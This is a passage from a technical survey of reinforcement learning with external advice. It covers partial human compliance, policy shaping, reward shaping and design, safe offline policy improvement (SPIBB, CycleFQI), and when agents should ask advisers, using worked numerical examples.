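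The contraction proof needs one more step, which is to show that the bound for the maximum and for the average also holds for a weighted average of the two. It does, provided the weights are the same for both guesses.

The weights may vary from state to state, for instance with the amount of data available in each, but like the probabilities in π_c, they must not depend on the value estimates. If they do, a round of iteration can make an error in the estimates larger. In s2, the gap between the maximum and the average is 20, so if an error of 1 in the estimates shifts λ by 0.1, that shift changes the value by 2.

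### A person who does not always comply

The same equation applies when a machine gives advice and a person decides. People often disregard such advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations and reduced profitability by almost 6%. In their model, the person in state s follows the recommendation with probability θ(s) and otherwise acts from habit, which takes the place of π_c in the equation, with λ(s) = 1 − θ(s). *AI Recommendation Systems for Lane-Changing Using Adherence-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this model to drivers.

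Suppose a person in the two-state example habitually takes a1 in s1 and a2 in s2. For someone who always complies, the best recommendations are a2 in s1 and a1 in s2, which earn 10. With θ = 0.5, the person takes a1 in s1 half the time and earns 1. Otherwise, the person reaches s2 and takes either action with equal probability, earning 0 on average. The overall average is 0.5. If the machine instead recommends a1 in s1, the person always earns 1 because the recommendation matches the habit.

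Recommending a2 in s1 earns 1 − 11θ + 20θ² on average, which is more than 1 only when θ is above 0.55.

| θ | Earned if the machine recommends a2 in s1 | Earned if it recommends a1 in s1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

A person who complies a quarter of the time does worse here than one who never complies, because the advice leads to s2, where the habitual action is wrong. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for every compliance rate θ strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which the recommendations meant for a perfect follower leave the person arbitrarily worse off than the habit alone.

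If the machine adjusts its recommendations to θ, higher compliance never reduces the value, because the machine can reproduce a less compliant person's behaviour by recommending the habit some of the time. The best recommendation changes only at certain thresholds, such as 0.55 in the example. Above the highest threshold, the best recommendation is the same as for someone who always complies.

How much these adjustments matter depends on the habit. In one simulation, a worker decided when to repair a deteriorating machine. If the worker's habit was never to repair it, the recommendations meant for a perfect follower were best only when θ was at least 0.88, and below that they lost up to 13% of the attainable return. With a more sensible habit, the largest loss was 4%. In a simplified medical problem with three drug doses, the largest loss was 6.5% when the doctor habitually gave the low dose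 and close to zero when the doctor habitually gave the high dose.

Partial compliance can also do better than either the person or the machine alone if both make mistakes. Suppose the person's habit is a1 in both states, which earns 1, and the machine recommends a2 in both, which would earn −10. With θ = 0.25, the person enters s2 a quarter of the time, usually takes the right action there (a1), and earns 2 on average.

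### What the compliance model assumes

The calculations above treat compliance as random and independent at each step. Suppose instead that half of all people follow every recommendation and the other half follow none. For people with the original habit, recommending a2 in s1 and a1 in s2 then earns 10 from those who comply and 1 from those who don't. The average reward is 5.5, although average compliance is still 0.5. A machine designed for independent compliance would recommend a1 in s1 and earn 1. It could do better if the state included whether the person follows recommendations, or if it estimated this from earlier decisions.

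If the machine knows only a range for θ, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that planning for the lowest θ in that range gives the best guarantee. With θ between 0.5 and 0.9, the machine recommends a1 in s1, which guarantees 1. This caution can give up a lot of reward, since recommending a2 would earn 7.3 on average if θ were actually 0.9. They also remark that the lowest θ is the worst case for all recommendations, but this is false in the table, where recommending a2 in s1 earns less at θ = 0.25 than at θ = 0. The theorem requires this property only for the recommendations that are best at the lowest θ, and it holds for them.

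The model also assumes that the person's fallback action does not depend on the advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, instead assume that a person who rejects a recommendation takes one of the other actions. Suppose a person without advice takes a1 in s2 with probability 0.8, which makes s2 worth 6, and the machine then recommends a1 with θ = 0.5. Under the first assumption, the recommendation raises the probability of a1 to 0.9 and the value of s2 to 8. Under the second, it lowers the probability to 0.5 and the value to 0.

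In the second model, the machine therefore needs the option of giving no advice, which Chen, Li and colleagues call deferring. They also consider a penalty for each piece of advice, so that the machine advises only where this raises the value by more than the penalty. If compliance with a1 in s2 were 0.95, recommending it would raise the value from 6 to 9, and the machine should do so if the penalty is below 3. *When not to help* (2025) also lets the machine withhold advice, but assumes that the advice is always correct.

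Chen, Li and colleagues state that in their model, too, higher compliance never lowers the attainable value. Under their formula, this holds only if recommending an action never makes it less likely than it would be by habit. If a person always did the opposite of what the machine recommended, the machine could recommend a2 in s2 and get a1 every time. Higher compliance with a2 would then reduce the value.

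Their learning algorithm relies on this property. It starts by assuming full compliance and lowers its compliance estimates as it observes more decisions, so in the two-state example it would start by sending people to s2. If the machine already knows everything except the compliance rates, the number of episodes with clearly suboptimal advice grows at most in proportion to H²S²A, ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode.

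Compliance is hard to measure when the recommendation matches the person's habit, because they take the same action whether or not they follow the advice. A machine that recommends a1 in s1 to the person in the table cannot detect whether that person has become more willing to follow advice.

Some people follow advice only partway. If a system recommends a thermostat setting of 19 degrees to someone who usually chooses 23, the person may settle on 21, which a policy that chooses randomly between 19 and 23 never selects. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore allows any probability P(a|r,s) of action a after recommendation r in state s. The value of a state is then the maximum over recommendations of Σ_a P(a|r,s) Q(s,a). This is a maximum of averages with fixed weights, so the contraction proof still applies.

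Past advice can also change later compliance. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models the probability that a patient carries out a recommended treatment as a function of an engagement level, which changes with earlier recommendations and whether the patient followed them. If the state includes this level, λ is again a fixed function of the state. If the machine can estimate the level, it can then account for how a recommendation may raise or lower later compliance, even when the immediate benefit is small.

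### Multiplying the two policies

Another way to combine two policies is to multiply their probabilities for each action and rescale the products so that they sum to 1. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues proposed this in *Policy Shaping* (2013) for a teacher who labels a learner's actions right or wrong. Each label is correct with probability C. For two actions, the labels favour the first over the second by odds of

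(C/(1−C))^(Δ1 − Δ2)

where Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action. If a1 has two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones and a2 has none of either, the odds are 16 to 1 at C = 0.8 but only about 1.5 to 1 at C = 0.55. The agent multiplies the resulting probabilities by its own, which is the correct way to combine independent evidence about which action is best.

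Griffith and colleagues tested the method on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the teacher. On a scale where 0 is the result of the same learner without feedback and 1 is the maximum, it scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger when every action received a correct label. The best competing method, which turned the labels into numerical bonuses, scored 0.58 in Pac-Man and 0.16 in Frogger. When half the actions received a label and 80% of the labels were correct, Griffith and colleagues' method scored higher than the competing method in Frogger but lower in Pac-Man.

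Plisnier and colleagues' method, Directed Policy Gradient, does the multiplication inside the agent's neural network. The network takes the state and the advice as inputs, multiplies its own action probabilities by those of the advice, and rescales the result. Uniform advice has no effect. An order, which gives one action probability 1 and the others 0, determines the action. Soft advice gives every action a nonzero probability.

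Suppose soft advice in s2 gives probability 0.01 to a1, the good action, and 0.99 to a2. The table shows how often the environment executes a1 as the learner becomes more certain of it.

| Learner's probability of a1 | Multiplied by soft advice | Weighted average with λ = 0.5 | Under an order to take a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
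| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0 |

If soft advice is combined with the learner's own policy by a weighted average, the learner can never cancel it, because the advice always keeps its share of the decisions. If the two are multiplied, a learner that becomes certain enough does cancel the advice, so the highest attainable value is V*, the same as without advice. Under orders it is V_C. Bad soft advice can still slow learning a great deal. An undecided learner takes a1 on only 1% of its visits to s2, so it has few chances to find out that a1 earns 10.

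Plisnier and colleagues see this as an advantage of policy-gradient methods over Q-learning and Sarsa, which usually keep exploring at a small fixed rate. At a rate of 0.001 (the fourth row of the table), the agent still takes the bad action on 9% of visits. Q-learning and Sarsa no longer have this disadvantage if their exploration rate falls to zero over time.

### The Five Rooms experiment

In 2018, Plisnier and colleagues tested Directed Policy Gradient on a grid of 29 by 27 cells, divided into five rooms with doors one cell wide. The agent earned 100 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each other cell. It chose among five movements, one towards each of four doors and one towards the goal. The best route took 54 steps and earned 94.6.

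The adviser was a program modelled on a small sample of people's advice. It ordered a particular movement before 5% of the agent's choices, about 1,000 times in 1,000 episodes. In the comparison condition, a program checked the agent's choices against the best movements equally often and subtracted 5 from the reward for each wrong choice. These penalties made no significant difference early in training and helped slightly towards the end. The orders improved returns early on, and the advised agent stayed ahead until the end.

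In a second test, the adviser gave 700 orders and then stopped. The agent ended up slightly better than one that had received 10,000 punishments. But an order gives the agent more information than a punishment, because it specifies which of five movements to make, while a punishment only rules one out. Comparing the number of interventions therefore overstates how much more efficiently the agent used the advice. The result also comes from a single maze and a network with one small hidden layer.

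### Uncertain human guidance

People are not always sure of their advice. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, let an adviser rate places on a map from −2 to 2. The system converts each rating into degrees of belief that the place is good, disbelief, and uncertainty, which sum to 1. It then combines these with the agent's initial probabilities for the movements that lead there. This happens once, before training, so the advice affects where the agent starts learning but does not restrict it afterwards.

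Suppose the agent initially chooses each of four directions with probability 0.25, and the adviser gives the highest rating to the cell on the right. By the paper's formulas, the probability of moving right becomes 0.57 if the adviser is certain and 0.35 if the adviser's uncertainty is 0.5. The lowest rating with no uncertainty works like a prohibition, reducing the probability to 0.

The test used a 12 by 12 frozen lake where 20% of the cells were holes, and the agent earned a reward of 1 each time it reached the goal. Over 10,000 episodes, an agent without advice earned 698 on average. One of the two researchers then acted as the adviser and rated 10% of the cells.

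| Uncertainty | Total reward with advice on 10% of cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9,768 |
| 0.2 | 8,538 |
| 0.4 | 6,121 |
| 0.6 | 3,489 |
| 0.8 | 1,126 |

At an uncertainty of 0.6 or more, the differences from the unadvised agent were not statistically significant. The adviser knew the whole map, and Dagenais and David set the uncertainty levels artificially, so the experiment measures how much benefit remains when a system discounts sound advice. Advisers who are really uncertain also make mistakes, which could lead the agent into holes.

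### Advice as extra reward

A bonus for an advised action can change which policy is best, as the bonus of 25 for a2 in s2 did. Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer assigns a potential Φ(s) to every state, and each step earns an additional

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, and the two terms cancel after discounting. If the final state's potential is 0, shaping changes the total reward only by −Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent does. With Φ(s2) = 5, Φ(s1) = 0 and γ = 1, going from s1 to s2 earns 5 immediately, and taking a1 there then earns 5 instead of 10. The total is still 10, but the agent receives half of it one step earlier. Shaping of this kind can therefore speed up learning but can never make an agent follow bad advice permanently.

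Experts may find it difficult to express their advice as a potential. A 2015 method tried to learn a potential over state-action pairs from any bonus the expert chose. With such potentials, the agent must add Φ(s,a) back to its learned values before comparing actions. Its developers believed this correction was unnecessary if all potentials started at 0.

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the error. The agent has to add back the current potential, not the initial one. In the two-state example, a bonus of 25 for a2 in s2 leads to a learned potential of −25 for that action. The shaping reward is then 0 − (−25) = 25, the same as the original bonus. The agent values a2 at 15 and a1 at 10, so it chooses a2. Adding back the current potential reduces the value of a2 to −10, so the agent correctly chooses a1.

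A test on a grid of four cells, with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal, confirmed this. The 2015 method never learned the best route, even with more exploration, but the corrected version did. With a good expert, however, the corrected version learned more slowly than an agent without advice. While the potentials are still falling, the correction subtracts more than the agent has received in bonuses, which discourages the advised actions.

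Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed leaving the reward unchanged. Their method, PIES, learns a separate value for the expert's bonuses and adds it to the task value only when the agent chooses an action. The weight on this added value falls from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes, so the advice has no lasting effect on the best policy. PIES overcame the bad advice in the small grid and learned faster with good advice in a larger grid and a pole-balancing task. But in the small grid, the best results came from removing bad advice after 5 episodes and good advice after 50, so a designer who does not know how good the advice is would have to guess when to remove it.

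### Rewards that discourage inadmissible actions

Sometimes a designer who wants to change the agent's best policy can do so only through rewards. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) look for the smallest change to the rewards that makes every nearly optimal policy avoid forbidden actions. They measure the size of the change by squaring the change to each reward, adding the squares and taking the square root.

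Suppose a2 in s1 is forbidden. It leads to a return of 10, while a1 earns 1, so the designer has to close a gap of 9. Raising the reward for a1 in s1 by 9 would do this, but the change would have a Euclidean norm of 9. A smaller change is to raise that reward by 3, lower the reward for a2 in s1 by 3, and lower the reward for a1 in s2 by 3. Both actions in s1 then return 4, and the change has a norm of √27, or about 5.2. A slightly larger change makes a1 strictly better.

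In larger problems, finding the optimal change to the rewards is NP-hard, and so is approximating it reasonably closely. Steering an agent towards one particular policy is much easier. The hard part is choosing which permitted policy to aim for, because the number of permitted policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. If actions do not influence the next state, the problem is easy because the designer can treat each state separately. Removing a forbidden action directly is easy in any problem.

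For the general case, Banihashem and colleagues use a local search. It starts from the best permitted policy, bans one of that policy's actions at a time, and keeps the resulting policy if it gives a better balance between the size of the reward change and the agent's performance on the original task. In one test, the agent tended to walk on grass that the designer wanted to protect. The best permitted policy went around the grass to the same goal. The search found a policy that went to a different goal, which earned less under the original rewards but required a smaller change to them.

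## Keeping an existing policy where data are scarce

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent must learn a new policy from records of an old one without trying anything out. A hospital may have years of treatment records but no permission to experiment. In crop management, the result of a bad change may take years to appear.

The obvious method works badly where records are few. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from the records, then solves the estimated problem as if it were the real one. Suppose s2 in the two-state example has a third action, a3, which earns 30 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, or −6 on average. The old policy always goes to s2, where it takes a1 99% of the time and a3 1% of the time, earning 9.84 on average. In 100 episodes, a3 occurs about once. If it earns 30 that time, the learner will take a3 every time, expecting 30 but earning −6 on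 average. Any one rarely tried action is unlikely to have such a misleading record, but a large problem has many such actions, and choosing the action with the highest estimated value favors those whose records overstate their value.

### SPIBB step by step

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, change the old policy only where the records support a change. Their algorithm is known as SPIBB. The old policy, which they call the baseline, is the advice policy π_c here. The designer also sets a threshold m:

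- SPIBB counts how often each pair of state and action occurs in the records. Pairs with fewer than m occurrences are rare.
- It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities, and from them the action values Q of the current policy, starting with π_c.
- In each state, it gives every rare action the same probability as π_c does.
- It gives all the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value.
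- It recalculates Q for the new policy and repeats the previous two steps until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate one round of changes in a state with four actions. The last column shows a variant that may also reduce the probability of a rare action but not raise it.

| Action | Estimated value | Rare? | Old policy | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
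| 2 | 2 | no | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | no | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The estimated value is 2.6 for the old policy, 3.0 for SPIBB's policy and 3.2 for the variant's. Always taking action 4 has an estimated value of 4, but that estimate comes from only a few observations.

In the example with a3, SPIBB keeps the probability of a3 at 0.01. The resulting policy has an estimated value of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 30 = 10.2 and a true value of 9.84, so the estimate is off by 0.36 instead of 36.

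A state in which all actions are rare is an advised state. So is a state with only one well-observed action, because that action gets back exactly the probability it had before. SPIBB can therefore change behaviour only where the records contain at least two actions often enough to compare them. The value of a state is

V(s) = Σ_{a rare} π_c(a|s) Q(s,a) + w(s) · max_{a not rare} Q(s,a)

where w(s) is the total probability that π_c gives to the well-observed actions. This has the form of the equation for partial advice, except that the maximum covers only well-observed actions. The weights do not depend on the value estimates, so the solution is again unique. A neural network can also learn these values, using r + γV(s′) as its target.

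### What the theorem guarantees

Let J(π) be the true expected discounted reward of a policy π from the starting state, and Ĵ(π) the same quantity in the estimated problem. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy π_new satisfies J(π_new) ≥ J(π_c) − ζ, where

ζ = (4V_max/(1−γ)) √[ (2/m) log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ] − [Ĵ(π_new) − Ĵ(π_c)]

V_max is an upper limit on the size of the return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The first term allows for errors in the estimated problem. The last bracket is the improvement predicted from the estimates, which is never negative because SPIBB could have kept π_c.

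One of the test problems was a 5 by 5 grid with 4 actions and γ = 0.95. The only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, so V_max is 1. With m = 20 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 25.6, the square root is 1.60, and the first term is 80 × 1.60 = 128. All returns lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. The first term falls below 1 only when m exceeds about 328,000, and it reaches 0.1 when m is about 33 million.

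Accepting a 50% chance of failure would lower the 128 only to 122. The bound is loose mostly because of the factor 4/(1−γ) and 2^|S|, which grows with every added state. Laroche and colleagues suspect they could halve the first term but have not proved it. The theorem is more useful for showing the effect of the threshold m. Quadrupling m halves the possible loss from estimation errors but leaves fewer actions that SPIBB may change, and if m exceeds every count, SPIBB returns the old policy unchanged.

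The proof assumes that π_c produced the records. A state-action pair is then rare because π_c seldom reaches the state or seldom takes the action, and an error there has little effect on the return, as with a3.

### Tests of SPIBB

On the grid, a move went in the intended direction 75% of the time. The old policy had a return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of records and looked at the average result and the worst 1% of runs. Directly solving the estimated problem did better than the old policy on average, but its worst runs were catastrophic, sometimes even with many records, because some actions still occurred only once or twice. SPIBB did no worse than the old policy even in its worst runs, except with a low threshold and only 10 recorded episodes. The variant did better than SPIBB, although it has no proven guarantee.

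Other cautious methods worked less well. One planned for the worst case consistent with the records. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, and ignored the goal. Another lowered the reward for rarely observed actions. It did as well as the variant on average, but it had some catastrophic runs and worked only within a narrow range of penalties.

SPIBB is less useful when the old policy is poor. On randomly generated problems with a poor old policy, solving them directly was safe and gave higher returns, while SPIBB changed the policy too little when data were scarce. When the old policy was nearly optimal, only SPIBB and its variant were safe.

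### Softer limits and unknown old policies

A fixed threshold treats 19 observations very differently from 20. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget for changes in each state:

Σ_a e(s,a) |π(a|s) − π_c(a|s)| ≤ ε

Here e(s,a) is a bound on the estimation error, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. If it is 0.1 for a common action and 0.5 for a rare one, moving probability p from the common action to the rare one uses 0.6p of the error budget. A budget of 0.12 therefore allows a shift of 0.2. SPIBB would allow no increase for the rare action.

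If the new policy's actions also have an estimated average advantage of at least 0 over π_c in every state, the loss is at most εV_max/(1−γ). Limiting the loss to 0.1 on the grid would require an ε of 0.005. With 20 observations of each of two actions, the new policy could then move only 0.3% of the probability from one to the other. Nadjahi and colleagues used far larger values of ε in their experiments, and the soft method still did better than SPIBB both on average and in its worst runs.

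Both methods need the old policy's probabilities, which are missing from data such as hospital records. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) estimate π_c(a|s) as the share of visits to s in which the recorded action was a. Using this estimate adds a term to ζ that depends on the number of recorded episodes and that no choice of threshold can reduce. With 1,000 episodes on the grid and the new error probability δ′ also set to 0.05, the term would be about 16 by their formula.

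They also tested the methods on a simulated helicopter that gets a higher reward the closer it is to one corner of an area when it leaves. Position and velocity vary continuously, so exact states hardly ever recur, and the programs instead added up how similar the recorded states were to the state in question. A neural network trained on the recorded actions estimated the old policy, whose true average return was 2.27.

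| Method | Average return, 3,000 steps recorded | Runs better than old policy | Average return, 10,000 steps recorded | Runs better than old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of old policy | 1.47 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 3.2% |
| SPIBB, old policy known | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, old policy estimated | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Soft method, old policy known | 2.99 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 100% |
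| Soft method, old policy estimated | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
| No restriction | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 7.6% |

SPIBB gained almost nothing on average with 3,000 steps and an estimate of the old policy. With 10,000 steps, not knowing the old policy mattered much less.

*Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) extends SPIBB to old policies with memory, such as a maintenance schedule that depends on past inspections. It represents the old policy as a machine with a finite number of memory states. AT50, which repeats its previous action within a band, can be represented this way. The method counts how often each combination of memory state, observation and action occurs, and changes only the action probabilities, not the rules for updating the memory. The guarantee assumes that a limited stretch of history is enough to predict what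 follows. In tests on three standard problems, the method also reliably improved on the old policy where this assumption did not hold.

### CycleFQI

In SPIBB, the number of records determines what is fixed. In other cases, people choose which decisions can change, regardless of the number of records. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* divides a day of diabetes care into morning, day, evening and night. An update set U lists the stages in which the algorithm may change the policy, and the other stages keep given policies, such as clinical protocols.

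The algorithm, CycleFQI, learns a separate action-value function Q_k for each stage k. It works from individual recorded steps, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. In every round, it calculates a target for each step:

- if the stage continues, the target is r + V_k(s′);
- if the step ends the stage, the target is r + γ_k V_{k+1}(s″), where s″ is the state in which the next stage begins.

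V_k comes from Q_k as in the advised Bellman equation, with the stages in U as the free states. The stage after night is the following morning. A regression then fits each Q_k to the targets for its stage, and the next round uses the fitted functions.

Discounting applies only between stages. In the diabetes experiments, γ_k is 0.9 after the night and 1 after the other stages. A single round may therefore bring two guesses no closer together, but after as many rounds as the longest possible day has steps, the distance between them is at most 0.9 times what it was.

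In the simulation, the agent chose insulin, meals, exercise and bedtime, among other things. It lost 3 points for each hour with blood glucose below 70 mg/dL, 2 for each hour above 250, and 1 for each hour between 180 and 250. The table shows average totals over 50 days. In the partly fixed case, the morning and night policies chose actions at random. The comparison method used a single model for all four stages.

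| Recorded steps per stage | CycleFQI, all stages | CycleFQI, day and evening only | Single model, all stages | Single model, day and evening only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.7 | −39.8 | −350.7 | −187.7 |
| 200 | −54.0 | −93.8 | −119.6 | −96.7 |
| 500 | −41.6 | −57.0 | −336.5 | −130.6 |

Random choices in all four stages lost 259.5 points, so changing only the day and evening policies avoided 64% to 85% of that loss. If the values were exact, learning in all four stages could never do worse than learning in two. The small reversal at 100 steps is within the statistical uncertainty.

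The drop from −39.8 to −93.8 with twice as many records is harder to explain, since the standard errors are only about 2. The appendix describes training with one random seed, so the standard errors probably measure variation between simulated runs of the same policy, not variation from the choice of training data.

The real records came from 25 elderly people with type 1 diabetes over 33 non-consecutive days. CycleFQI learned policies for all four stages, for morning and day only, for evening and night only, and for no stages, again with random choices in the fixed stages. The estimated values, which the paper presents only as box plots, were higher for CycleFQI than for the single model, particularly when CycleFQI could change all four stages. None of these experiments fixed an actual clinical protocol.

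### Estimating values without a trial

For the box plots, CycleFQI learned from 80% of the diabetes records and estimated values in states from the other 20%. This shows how the estimates behave in new states, but not whether they are right, because the same estimates are used to select the actions and score them. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is 0.5 on average. In a fixed stage, the algorithm averages the two estimates instead, so the errors cancel on average. Changing the policy in more stages can therefore raise the estimated value even if the policy is no better.

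A second analysis retrained the system on 100 random resamples of the training records. The average estimated values were above the discounted rewards from the patients' actual decisions, with more variation in the morning. But CycleFQI ran for only 100 rounds, and each round carries rewards back by one decision. With at least 17 decisions a day, 100 rounds cover less than six days. At a discount of 0.9 per day, those days account for less than half of the long-run total. If these estimates came from the regression and started at 0, they left out more than half of the future penalties and would be too high.

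The paper also describes a method that learns a policy from one part of the records, estimates that policy's value from another part, and calculates a confidence region. In a simulated problem with three stages, regions meant to contain the true values 95% of the time did so in 99.5% of trials with 600 samples and in 95% of trials with 2,400. The diabetes data are much messier than this simulation, in which rewards and transitions followed simple linear formulas.

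Importance sampling is an alternative that needs no model of the environment. It averages the recorded returns, weighting each episode by how much more likely its actions are under the composite policy than under the old one. These estimates vary widely when episodes are long, but steps in C do not affect the weight if the composite policy keeps the old policy there. Suppose episodes last 20 steps and, in each free state, the composite policy always takes an action that the old one took half the time. Only about one recorded episode in a million matches the composite policy if all 20 steps are in free states, compared with about one in 32 if only 5 steps are. This advantage disappears if the advice in C is a new protocol that the records do not follow.

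### When a change in one stage affects the next

Changing the policy in one stage may change which states occur in a later stage, even if the later stage's policy is fixed. Suppose 1% of recorded evenings begin with glucose below 90 mg/dL, and a new daytime policy with more insulin raises this to 40%. The evening protocol is unchanged, but only 1% of the records show how such evenings turn out. Errors in the estimated values of these evenings hardly mattered under the old daytime policy, but now affect 40% of days. The algorithm also used these estimates to choose the daytime policy, so it tends to choose one that leads to evenings whose values are overestimated. The changed evenings then affect the next morning, and so on around the cycle.

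Weighting actions by the fixed policy's known probabilities, as in the corrected Q-learning target, removes part of the error. In the two-state example, if the advice in s2 is to take a1 with probability 0.5, s2 is worth 0 and the agent should take the sure reward in s1. But if the records contain only 10 visits to s2, the average recorded return is above 1 whenever a1 occurred at least six times, which has probability 38%. The agent would then wrongly go to s2. The corrected average is exactly 0, provided both actions occur in the records. The correction doesn't reduce error from uncertain rewards or transitions.

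CycleFQI's guarantee assumes that no policy visits any combination of state and action more than κ times as often as that combination occurs in the records. The bound on the loss grows with √κ. In the evening example, κ is at least 40, which makes the bound at least 6.3 times as large as with κ = 1. Even with κ = 1, the bound is very loose, because it multiplies the regression error by 57,800 for a day of 17 decisions.

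If the new policy leads to states outside the records, no finite κ exists and the guarantee does not apply. The experiments used random forests, a regression method that predicts by averaging recorded targets. If no recorded evening begins below 90 mg/dL, for example, an evening that begins at 60 may get the same value as one that begins at 90, although low glucose carries the highest penalty.

SPIBB limits this problem by giving extra probability only to actions that appear at least m times in the records, so there are at least m examples of what followed each one. CycleFQI has no such check, and its paper leaves penalties for poorly covered states to future work. If the old policy is known, a designer could use SPIBB's value equation within the stages in U, so that the algorithm changes behaviour only where people permit it and the records contain enough examples.

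## Deciding when to ask for advice and how far to extend it

In the methods so far, something outside the agent's control determined where the advice applied, such as a clinical protocol, a safety margin or, in SPIBB, a count of past records. An agent can also choose for itself which states to ask for advice in. Each request takes some of the adviser's limited time.

### The ask action

Suppose the agent can pay a fee k in any state to let the adviser choose the action for that step. Let W(s) be the expected return from s if the adviser chooses there, before subtracting the fee. The value of the state is then

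V(s) = max { max_a Q(s,a), W(s) − k }

The agent should ask for advice when the adviser's action is worth at least k more than the agent's own best action, where k is the fixed fee for asking. The contraction proof still applies because subtracting the same fee from two estimates of the value function does not change the distance between them, and taking the larger of the values for asking and not asking cannot increase it.

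As with fixed advice, asking helps only if the agent is unsure of the action values or the adviser has information the agent lacks. Otherwise, W(s) is an average of values the agent already knows, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

In the coin-toss version of the two-state example, where only the expert sees whether the payoffs in s2 are swapped, s2 is worth 0 without advice. If the expert is always right and charges a fee k, asking in s2 is worth 10 − k. If k is below 9, the agent should go to s2 and ask. If k is between 9 and 10, it should take the sure reward of 1 in s1, but should still ask if it starts in s2. If k is above 10, it should never ask. If the expert is right only 75% of the time, the thresholds fall to 4 and 5.

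The agent can ask for advice without following it. If the expert is right only 20% of the time, following the advice in s2 earns −6 on average, but doing the opposite earns 6. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies this possibility for predictions, where a program pays to see an expert's answer and learns to correct it.

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) measures the penalty for asking in units of solved tasks. A program learns when to consult a stronger model, and its return is 1 for a solved task minus a fixed penalty for each consultation. The designer chooses the total penalty for consulting at every opportunity. If that total is 0.5 and a task offers ten opportunities, the penalty per consultation is about 0.05, so a consultation must raise the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points to be worthwhile. The method uses γ = 1 because discounting would shrink the final reward relative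 to the immediate penalty. At γ = 0.9, for instance, a success ten steps later would count for only 0.35.

The wait for an answer also affects when an agent should ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that cannot continue a task without some missing information, which it can search for or request from a person. The best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed, then ask. If the fee for asking is 4 and the expected cost of waiting is 6, a successful search saves 10. A search that costs 1 is therefore worthwhile while its chance of success is above 10%.

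### Limits on questions and on human control

A designer may limit the number of questions instead of charging a fee. The state must then include the number of questions left. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, Mguni, Yang and colleagues prove for costly interventions in general that the Bellman operator remains a contraction when the state includes the remaining budget.

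Under such a limit, each question the agent asks leaves it with one fewer for later. Suppose the agent has one question left. Asking now would add 3 to its return, but with probability 0.5 it will later reach a state where asking would add 10. Saving the question would add 5 on average, so the agent should not ask yet.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) limits the share of time a machine relies on a person. At each step, a switch that depends on the state selects one of two modes. In the autonomous mode, the machine chooses an action based on the state alone. In the second mode, it also learns which action the person intends. The long-run share of steps in the second mode must not exceed δ. For example, an automated car might consult its driver for at most 10% of the driving time.

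The machine uses the person's intention as evidence and may take a different action. In one of the paper's examples, it always does the opposite of what the person intends. The intention is useful when hidden conditions affect both the person's choice and the outcome, as the coin does. Without such conditions, the machine can do equally well without knowing the intention.

If the agent in the coin example may consult a perfect expert in at most 40% of episodes, it should go to s2 in those episodes and take the sure reward in the rest. It then earns an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 per episode. Raising the limit by one percentage point adds 0.09 to this average, so each extra consultation is worth 9. This is also the fee at which the agent would be indifferent between consulting the expert and taking the sure reward.

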